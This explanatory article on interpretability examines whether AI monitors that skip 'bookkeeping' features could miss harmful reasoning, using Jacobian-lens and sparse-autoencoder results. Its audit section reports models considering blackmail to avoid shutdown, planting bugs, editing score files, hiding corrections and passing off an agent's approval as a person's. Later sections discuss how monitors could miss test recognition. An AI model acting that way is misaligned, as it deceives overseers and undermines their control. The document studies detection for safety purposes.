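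Null-space latents make up 40 percent of the layer's dense latents. Adding the first-letter latents brings the share to 60 percent, or somewhat less if some latents pass both tests. That is a larger share than in the study as a whole, where Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents. But the null-space test shows only where a latent points, and some null-space latents have no known function.

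Layer 25 is also unrepresentative of the rest of Gemma. The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, and first-letter latents are dense only in the last layer. Adding up the counts from each layer wouldn't give a total for the model, because many layers share the same signals and the sum would count them more than once. Sun and colleagues found that the subspaces the densest latents span change little between layers 0 and 4 or between layers 10 and 22.

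The count also depends on how the SAE divides up a signal. A quantity that varies in both directions takes two latents, so 105 latents could represent little more than half as many directions. There are 114 first-letter latents for 26 letters because the SAE often has one latent for a letter and others for its common combinations. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features. When they removed the dense subspace and retrained the SAE, few dense latents appeared. This is good evidence that the signals belong to Gemma, but not that there are 105 of them.

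### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* approaches the question from the other side, by identifying the part of an activation that the model could put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to an activation in a middle layer. The change affects the final activation at the same token and at every later one. For very small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) can describe it. The researchers averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions:

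J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the activation after the last layer at the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

where norm is the final rescaling and W is the unembedding. The highest scores belong to the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. A single prompt's Jacobian would also reflect how that particular text uses the information, and averaging removes most of this.

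For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens returns "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The simpler method that revealed the numbers stored at filler dots replaces J with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. It works well in late layers but less well in early ones, where the model represents information differently. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, using a similar prompt. The simpler method finds "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while the J-lens finds "spiders" from layer 21.

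### How much the J-space holds

The J-lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, which is more directions than an activation has dimensions. With no limit on how many to use, one could probably rebuild any activation from them, and everything would count as sayable. *Verbalizable Representations* therefore defines the J-space as the set of points that a few of these directions can produce:

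c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

Each v is the direction for one token, no c is negative, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation is the point of this form closest to the activation, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

To arrive at the limit of 25, the researchers added word directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the first third of the layers, almost no directions passed this test. In the middle layers, the typical number levelled off at about 25. Those 25 directions never explained more than 10 percent of the activations' variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained.

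*J-Space* cautions that this figure doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10 percent of the model's dimensions, and that variance doesn't measure information. A signal can vary a lot without conveying much information, as the almost constant activations at attention sinks show.

Twenty-five directions also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because one idea can bring up several related words. After Claude read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens returned "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at any given comma across all the middle layers combined, but only one or two in a single layer. In lists from one category, nearly all 80 words in the category were present after Claude had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. This looks more like one representation of the category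 than 80 separate memories.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache likewise argue that redundant words may inflate the figure of 25 (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses). In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is not convinced by every detail about the J-space's structure, and thinks some of the results may not generalise to other models.

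### Features outside the J-space

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations* connects the J-space to SAE features. For each feature, the researchers passed its direction through the J-lens, which gives a score for every token, and measured how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens. Their measure is the excess kurtosis,

κ = average of ((s − m) / σ)⁴ − 3

where s is one token's score, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, κ is zero. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 score 20 standard deviations above an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, κ is about 15.

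A feature for limits and ranges in mathematical text has a κ of 20.9, higher than that of 99.9 percent of features. Its top tokens are forms of "limit" in more than one language, and it activates on phrases such as "strictly positive". Features with a κ of 0.5 or less include one for the variable in a countdown loop, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers. The J-lens words for these three features are unrelated to what activates them.

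A high κ can also mean that a feature makes the model write a particular word next. The researchers called these "motor" features and excluded them. They counted a feature as motor if, where it was most active, the actual next token was among the feature's ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10 percent of the time.

By this measure, the share of dictionary features that belonged to the J-space rose in the middle layers and peaked at about 15 percent. J-space features activate more strongly than the average feature but, in the later middle layers, less often. Their share of the active features in those layers is therefore smaller when each feature counts equally than when each is weighted by how strongly it activates.

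The appendix describes features with low κ as mostly syntactic or "surface-level bookkeeping". Its examples fit this description, but the researchers, who measured the κ of every feature, did not count how many of the low-scoring ones do bookkeeping. The 15 percent figure therefore measures what lies inside the J-space, and nobody has similarly measured the bookkeeping outside it.

A low κ can have other causes. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so a feature for an idea that takes several words might spread its scores across many tokens. Nanda points out that many models write numbers one digit at a time, yet a model that computes 22 on the way to an answer probably has a direction for 22, which the J-lens can't match to a single token. SAEs also have flaws, and one feature may combine something the model can say with something it can't.

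### Ordinary concepts lie mostly outside too

The strongest reason not to equate "outside the J-space" with "bookkeeping" is that ordinary concepts also lie mostly outside it. *Verbalizable Representations* obtained vectors for many concepts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" each one and recording the activation just before the reply. It subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which removes most of what the prompts have in common, and then looked for the 16 word directions that best rebuilt the remainder. These explained only 6 to 7 percent of a typical concept vector's variance, so about 93 percent lay outside the J-space.

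At least 90 percent of a whole activation also lies outside the sayable part, by a slightly different measure. An activation that contained no bookkeeping might therefore give about the same result. The 10 percent figure measures how much of the variance the sayable part accounts for, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the rest is bookkeeping.

The two parts of a concept vector have very different effects. In one test, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced the item with another from the same category, using either the whole word direction or one part of the concept vector. They scaled every change to the same length.

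| What they exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The parts of the concept vectors inside the J-space | 59% |
| The parts outside | 5% |

Even the 5 percent depended on the J-space. The effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values in all layers, so that the new item couldn't re-enter the J-space.

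These concept vectors might include some bookkeeping of their own, such as the length or spelling of the concept's name, but a further experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It used concepts that a prompt only implied, such as China in a question about a fact that depends on the country. For each concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it. The word directions explained more of the variance in these vectors, typically 10 to 15 percent, but most of the variance was still outside those directions.

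The outside part also had more influence here than elsewhere. Exchanging it changed the answer in 28 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 61 percent for the inside part. When the concept's word directions were held fixed, the figure for the outside part fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. So the outside part can lead later layers to produce the form of the concept that the model can put into words. It is hard to call the outside part bookkeeping when exchanging it can change the concept a model uses from China to France.

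A model can also use a concept through representations outside the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Claude to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so the continuation must have relied on another representation of the language that the swap didn't affect.

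### A count that enters the J-space on request

The J-space's contents also depend on the task. A model can keep count of the characters in a line without being disposed to say the number, but an instruction can create that disposition. The researchers told Claude to count the characters in each line silently. At the newline after a 40-character line, the J-lens returned "lines", "sentence" and "length" in the earlier layers and "forty" in the middle ones. Nearby numbers such as 39 and 41 also appeared.

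They then compared three tasks on the same passages. In one example, Claude had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, give the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Answer | After exchanging the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | A line break in about the right place | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
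| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Eleven passages showed the same pattern. In the third task, the model never writes a number, so the J-lens isn't merely detecting the word the model is about to write.

Claude probably keeps a count in all three cases, since it can place the line breaks without any numbers in the J-space. The question determines whether the count also takes a form that the model can report and use for other purposes. A census would therefore find line length in the J-space on questions about line length but not on ordinary text. Line length is still bookkeeping, because it is a fact about the page in every case, so whether the model can report something is separate from whether it is about the world.

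Parts of speech behave similarly. When Claude was asked for the next word of a passage, it chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. Words for "adjective" did appear there, at three positions in the passage, when Claude was asked what part of speech the next word would be, and it answered correctly.

When Claude was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" appeared in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded. The instruction changed what Claude was disposed to say about the code, but not its underlying representation of the code's language.

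### What distorts the counts

Counting by variance is sensitive to a few extreme tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the largest massive activation at an attention sink averages about 2,557. If a value of that size occurs once in every text of 1,024 tokens and that coordinate is close to zero elsewhere, it contributes about 6,400 to the variance. If each of the other 4,095 numbers in the activation had a variance of 0.1, together they would contribute about 410, so one number at one token would account for 94 percent of the total variance.

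Some interpretability tools avoid this problem by leaving out the first token. An SAE trained that way is not trained on the activations at that position, so its dictionary will underrepresent the attention sink. Leaving out the token can reduce the bookkeeping share of the variance from nearly all of it to much less, even though the model is the same.

Penalties on dense latents distort the dictionary. An SAE trained with such a penalty should have fewer dense latents, but the signals they track are still in the activations. The SAE then has to spread a signal such as sentence position over many rarer latents, which would raise the number of bookkeeping entries, or fail to reconstruct it, which would lower the number. Sun and colleagues argue instead for methods that can represent dense signals directly.

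Any count of latents omits the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If this error holds 20 percent of the variance and half of the remaining 80 percent is bookkeeping, the true bookkeeping share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, because the error has no latents to label. The oracle lens has the same problem on a larger scale. The constant vector b that an SAE adds to every reconstruction causes a smaller distortion. Sun and colleagues found a group of very frequently active latents that point along the same line as b. These latents may partly adjust the SAE's baseline rather than represent a separate signal in the model.

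Labels can mislead even when the reconstruction is good. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from passages that activated the latent. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those on which the latent was active.

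In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. The gap between the two was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the largest. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred. This left nothing consistent to explain, and scores fell to about chance.

A random network can yield explainable latents because its input already has structure. Each token occurs in only a small share of positions and always has the same input vector. A random network may largely preserve this pattern, so an SAE can learn a latent for "ferry" from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add such structure themselves, but do not determine the cause.

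The trained models differed from the random networks in the variety of tokens each latent responded to. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect if the model were combining words into more abstract features.

A latent for a single token is easy to count as bookkeeping, because it tracks the text itself and its label will score well. But it may only reflect that the input contains that token, whether or not the model uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAE results with those from randomised networks. For a count of bookkeeping, that would mean applying the same labels and cut-offs to a randomised copy of the model and checking how many "bookkeeping features" it has.

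## Whether harmful reasoning could hide in bookkeeping

A safety inspector who skips every feature labelled as bookkeeping could miss harmful reasoning for three reasons. The label could be wrong, a correctly labelled feature could share its tokens or directions with content, or the reasoning could take place in the part of the activations that nobody has labelled.

### Where content could go unseen

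Researchers have found many wrong labels, but most of them describe one kind of bookkeeping as another. A signal for the model's confidence can look like a list of strange fragments, and a latent for position in the paragraph can look like a newline counter. An inspector who skipped either one because of its wrong label would have lost nothing. The topic latents in Gemma are more worrying, because one of them tracked the topic of each text but was labeled as being about lists and enumerations, which sounds like formatting.

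Loose criteria also make some labels less informative than they sound. Sun and colleagues classed a dense latent as positional if its rank correlation with position was stronger than 0.4. At that cut-off, position accounts for 16 percent of the variance in the ranks (0.4 squared), and the rest could come from anything. Sun and colleagues wanted to explain why dense latents exist and did not claim that their classes were safe to ignore.

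Tokens that look like formatting can carry content, such as the intermediate values found at filler dots or the apparent comment on a bug found at the indentation of some code. Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia report another case in *External commentary*, the responses that Anthropic invited to its J-space study. They applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often returned phrases meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence", especially at punctuation and newlines. At the newline after the first line of a poem, for example, it returned these phrases, followed by words for "song" or "poem".

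When the three researchers then steered against these phrases at the punctuation and the chat template tokens after it, the model became less likely to notice that the user was making a pun. Steering at any single position didn't work, and deleting the directions mostly had no effect, so they call the result preliminary. If it holds up, the model partly interprets a sentence at tokens that an inspector might dismiss as layout.

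There is much less evidence that bookkeeping directions also carry content. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the line-count subspace from Haiku, only newline predictions became much worse. But Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space's directions use the same neurons as everything else, so skipping a whole neuron because it does some bookkeeping could mean skipping content too.

The largest gap is the unlabelled part, which includes more than half of Gemma's dense latents, whatever SAEs fail to reconstruct, and much of the variance outside the J-space. A list of known features cannot rule out harmful reasoning there, so the evidence has to be indirect.

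### The argument that the machinery is harmless

The best reason to think that bookkeeping is harmless is that its effects are narrow. If the line-count subspace also held a plan, removing it should have damaged more than line breaks. But researchers usually measure such damage as an average over ordinary text, which can miss rare contexts. If a direction matters at only one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the prediction error there by 5, the average error rises by only 0.00005.

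*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains an example of this problem, in which someone who tested only ordinary text would have concluded that certain attention heads hardly mattered. The researchers switched off the 1 percent of attention heads in the middle layers that best copy J-space content from token to token. In ordinary text, this changed Claude's top prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent when they switched off random heads. But when they inserted a concept into Claude's activations and asked what it noticed, Claude named the concept 54 percent of the time with all its heads and 9 percent of the time without those heads.

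Attention sinks look harmless for a different reason. Models with explicit biases or gates work at least as well without sinks, so a model doesn't need them for reasoning. This is weaker evidence about models that still have sinks, because a period token that serves as a sink could hold other information in its remaining dimensions.

A signal that never changes can't carry information, and the large values at sinks are nearly constant. In Llama 2 7B, the largest one still varies by about 700 times the median activation. But when Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these values with their averages, the model performed as well as before, so its performance on their tests didn't depend on any information the variation could carry.

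The last argument is that a model planning to deceive its overseers has to represent the overseers, what they can see, and what they would do if they found out. A count of 42 characters represents none of this. A plan might affect where a line breaks, but the model would not work out the plan in the line counter. This argument is convincing for features whose labels researchers have tested thoroughly. It doesn't apply to unlabelled activity, which could represent overseers in a form that nobody has recognised. It also assumes that harmful behaviour requires planning, but a model that has learned to behave badly in a certain kind of situation may only need to recognise the situation.

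### What happens without the J-space

The J-space lets researchers study the unlabelled part without naming anything in it. If they remove what they can read, whatever the model can still do must rely on the rest. *Verbalizable Representations* describes this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At every token, over a range of layers, the researchers deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens directions. They kept the directions for any words among Claude's ten most likely next tokens, because otherwise a failure might only have meant that Claude could no longer say the answer it had found.

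| Task | After the heaviest of three versions of the ablation |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage | About as good as before |
| Factual questions that require two steps | Near zero, from almost perfect |
| Summaries, translations, sonnets, analogies, trivia, decoding a simple cipher | Well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with its J-space intact |

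At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed Claude's predictions much less than it did on the two-step questions. The predictions that did change depended on something Claude had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

Claude's silent multi-step reasoning therefore seems to need the part of its activations that the J-lens can read. On a set of school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace what the J-space would otherwise hold. An inspector can read the written steps too.

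The tasks that were largely unaffected are less reassuring. They include classification, and recognising a test is closer to classification than to multi-step reasoning. Claude also still noticed a French sentence in a Spanish passage after the researchers had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. A model could perhaps notice an unusual situation in the same way and respond out of habit, with no plan for the J-lens to show. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, writing that "a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might do likewise".

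The researchers also can't predict which tasks need the J-space. Trivia questions depend on it but multiple-choice knowledge questions don't, and the reason isn't obvious. The researchers also swapped J-lens directions in 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such as replacing "France" with "China" in a question about the country's capital. The answer that fitted the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps between number words worked especially poorly. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. In either case, an inspector who relied on the J-lens could miss a silent calculation.

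In an invited response to the study, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious give a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. The study compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, which in the traditional theory sends its contents to every specialised system in the brain. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that differ in sophistication and connectivity, some of which might not use the J-space at all.

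Nanda's commentary makes a similar point about single concepts. If many circuits use the concept "basketball", sharing one direction for it is efficient. But if only one circuit produces the concept and only one other circuit reads it, using the shared direction has no such advantage.

### Audits in which intentions became readable

The best evidence on harmful reasoning comes from audits in which Claude did, or might have done, something wrong. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. As Claude read about the affair, the J-lens returned "leverage" and "scandal", and at the tag that closed the incriminating email it returned "evidence" and "leaked". For the shutdown notice, it returned "threat" and "survival". At the last position before Claude's reply, the words included "threatening",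 "assassination" and "murder".

In its normal state, Claude didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. A monitor that treated "murder" as a sign of intent would have raised a false alarm. The words show that the model recognised an opportunity and a danger, and perhaps considered coercion, but not that it would act.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, so the researchers asked whether Claude behaved well because it suspected a test. They removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Claude then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent). It still declined in the rest, usually on ethical grounds.

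Nanda has doubts about this result because removing the direction for "fake" also makes Claude less likely to write the word, which affects how it continues. The ablation might therefore have changed Claude's behaviour only by changing its written reasoning. The original runs provide a rough check. In about 52 of them (29 percent), Claude never wrote that it was in a test. If writing it were all that mattered, about 4 of those runs (7 percent) should have included a blackmail attempt, but none did. These numbers are small and come from only six prompts, but they agree with Nanda's view that the effect is probably real, though hard to separate from the effect of the words.

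The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found actual misconduct, and some of the readings came from tokens that an inspector might skip:

| What Claude did | Words from the J-lens | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Planted a bug after failing to find a real one | "panic", then "fake" | The comma where it changed course, then the word "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | A fragment of a field name, and function words |
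| Corrected a tool's wrong output without saying so | "hiding", then "secret" | The boundary of the tool call, then just after the wrong output |
| Presented another AI agent's approval as a person's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | The message it was writing, and the action itself |

An inspector who skipped punctuation, word fragments and message boundaries would have missed the readings "panic", "manipulation" and "hiding". These readings still need context. For example, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything wrong, and the researchers attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private.

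In another audit, the J-lens helped explain why Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some search results in its reply. The model had searched for recent research and received invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. At a position inside the results, the J-lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it. Nanda was particularly impressed by this case because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation himself.

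The researchers also examined models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Applied at the start of this model's replies to 40 ordinary coding requests, the J-lens returned words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which it almost never returned for a normal model. Another model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models that developers use in training. For this model, the J-lens returned "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Applying the unembedding directly, a simpler method, found neither word.

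These models may be easier to catch than one that acquired a bad goal by accident. Nanda warns that such training can make a model think about its special topic all the time. The coding model supports this concern, because the deceptive words appeared after it had read documents about cheating but before it had practised any. On requests unrelated to coding, the J-lens showed nothing unusual, so an inspector who didn't ask about code would have missed the problem.

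### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens returns single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. A plan whose main idea has no short name might not appear as any recognisable word.

Even when the J-lens gives a good list of words, it can't show how they relate. "Executive", "leverage" and "threat" could describe a model planning blackmail or a model noticing that someone else is planning it. The same problem arises with the marks that connect Bob to Rome. At some positions the words make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

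The J-lens also shows little in the first third of the layers. Early layers may contain nothing that the model could report, or the method may fail there. To look for a change at that depth without the J-lens, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names. They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about a third of the way through the model onward, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other.

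So something changes in the model at roughly the depth where the J-lens starts to work. The early layers could still contain thoughts that the J-lens can't read, but a long chain of silent reasoning would be hard to fit there. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so reasoning confined to the first third of the layers would have only a third of the usual number of steps.

The main study is also limited to a few Claude models. Nanda's replication on Qwen reproduced the central claims, but the tests on arithmetic and poetry failed, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so this test gives little evidence that Qwen used the intermediate fact at all. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy.

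Nanda's team also left out the first four tokens of each text when building the J-lens for Qwen, because the activations on those tokens were so large. This sensibly keeps attention sinks from distorting an average, but it also means the tool was fitted without the positions where some of the strongest bookkeeping signals occur.

Training could also change where a model represents harmful reasoning, so a check that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

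The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. Nanda expects it to be useful mainly for suggesting explanations that an auditor can test by other means, and he expects many false alarms. He notes that an automated auditor using the J-lens did moderately better than one using SAEs in some settings, but much worse at detecting cheating on tasks. The word "reward" is ambiguous, and no other single token describes such cheating well.

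### How much inspection can promise

Nanda (2025) had already argued, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that no current way of inspecting a model's internals could give strong guarantees. The usual case for interpretability is that a deceptive model can output whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. Nanda used to accept this argument, but now thinks it holds other methods to a higher standard than interpretability can meet, given superposition and the errors of the available tools. He applies this to "superintelligent" systems in particular, and doesn't expect tests of behaviour to be highly reliable for those either.

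The hardest problem is proving that deception is absent, because an inspector who finds no sign of it can't easily tell whether there was none or the tools missed it. In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations cover more like 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. A further comment pointed out that even when a latent is labelled, its exact strength can carry information that isn't in its label.

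Nanda nevertheless recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. By the end of that year he had turned away from the goal of complete understanding. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said his team now tests its methods on measurable tasks that stand in for specific safety goals. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. For bookkeeping, this approach would mean asking whether skipping certain features makes an inspector worse at a particular job, such as detecting sabotaged code, which is much easier to answer than what every feature means.

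### Flagging unusual mechanisms without naming them

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has proposed an approach that needs no labels. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of the diamond in the vault from Christiano and colleagues' work on ontology mismatch. It suggests starting with cases where nobody has tampered with the camera, finding the normal reason why the pictures show a diamond, and then checking whether the same reason applies to each new picture. If a thief has fooled the camera, the picture looks the same, but the AI predicts it for a different reason.

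The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes how this might work in a neural network. Researchers would first search for a formal explanation of why the model performs well on a trusted set of examples. The explanation would rely on features of the model's activations, which could be as obscure as the product of three activations. The researchers would then use only those features to predict the model's score on a new input. If they predict 0.3 and the model scores 0.9, the explanation from the trusted examples is missing something, and the case needs a closer look.

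This works well for bookkeeping features, because an explanation can include the product of three activations without naming it. An inspector wouldn't have to decide in advance which features are harmless.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, have tested simpler versions of the idea on "quirky" language models. Their *MAD research update* explains that these models learned to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The rule is sometimes right, so checking the model's answers won't always reveal that it used the rule. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy, correctly labelled examples, then had to flag cases in which the model was working differently. They separated normal from anomalous cases very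 well on some tasks, but the results were mixed overall.

In a real model, the first word of the prompt probably wouldn't signal a change of method, so the task could be harder in practice. The approach also can't tell unusual reasoning from harmful reasoning. Adding "@@" to ordinary prose disrupts Haiku's line counter, and repeating one word hundreds of times can imitate an attention sink. A good detector should flag both, although neither is harmful. If a model already misbehaves in the trusted examples, the normal explanation will include the misbehaviour.

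### Checks an auditor can run

Before skipping a bookkeeping feature, an auditor can measure how much of its activity the named variable explains. Most probes measure the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from Haiku's activations almost perfectly, but an auditor needs to know how well the count predicts the activations. An activation could encode the exact count and still carry a lot of other information. The curve they found doesn't show how much, because they averaged over all tokens with the same count, which removed any other differences between those tokens.

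Consider a latent labelled "position in sentence". All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The auditor groups tokens by their position, averages the latent's activity in each group, and compares the variance of these averages with the total:

explained share = variance of the group averages / total variance = 9 / 10 = 90%

The remaining variance is 1. Most people would accept the label at this point, but the remainder could still matter. Information theory gives an upper limit on what a varying signal can carry past random noise:

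bits per token ≤ ½ log₂(1 + S / N)

S is the variance of the signal, here the unexplained variance of 1, and N is the variance of the noise, which the formula assumes follows a bell curve. If the noise in what later layers read has a variance of 0.25, the limit is ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.25), or about 1.16 bits per token. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the conversation looks like a test.

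If position explained 99 percent of the variance instead, S would be 0.1 and the limit would fall to 0.24 bits. That is too little to answer the question reliably from one token, but five tokens together could carry 1.2 bits. Several latents could add up in the same way, so it makes sense to test related latents as a group. If a signal never varies, S and the limit are both zero.

The limit shows only what the latent could carry. To find out whether the model uses anything in the latent besides position, the auditor can replace the latent's activity at each token with its average for that position, which keeps the information about position and removes the rest. The test has to include prompts where safety matters, such as harmful requests, opportunities to cheat and signs that the model is being tested, because averaging the results over ordinary text could hide an effect on these prompts.

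Suppose the model refused 95 percent of harmful requests before the replacement. If it still refuses 95 percent afterwards, and its behaviour on the other prompts doesn't change, the auditor has a reasonable case for skipping the latent in that model. If refusals fall to 80 percent while predictions on ordinary text stay the same, the label "position in sentence" is incomplete, even though position explains 90 percent of the latent's activity.
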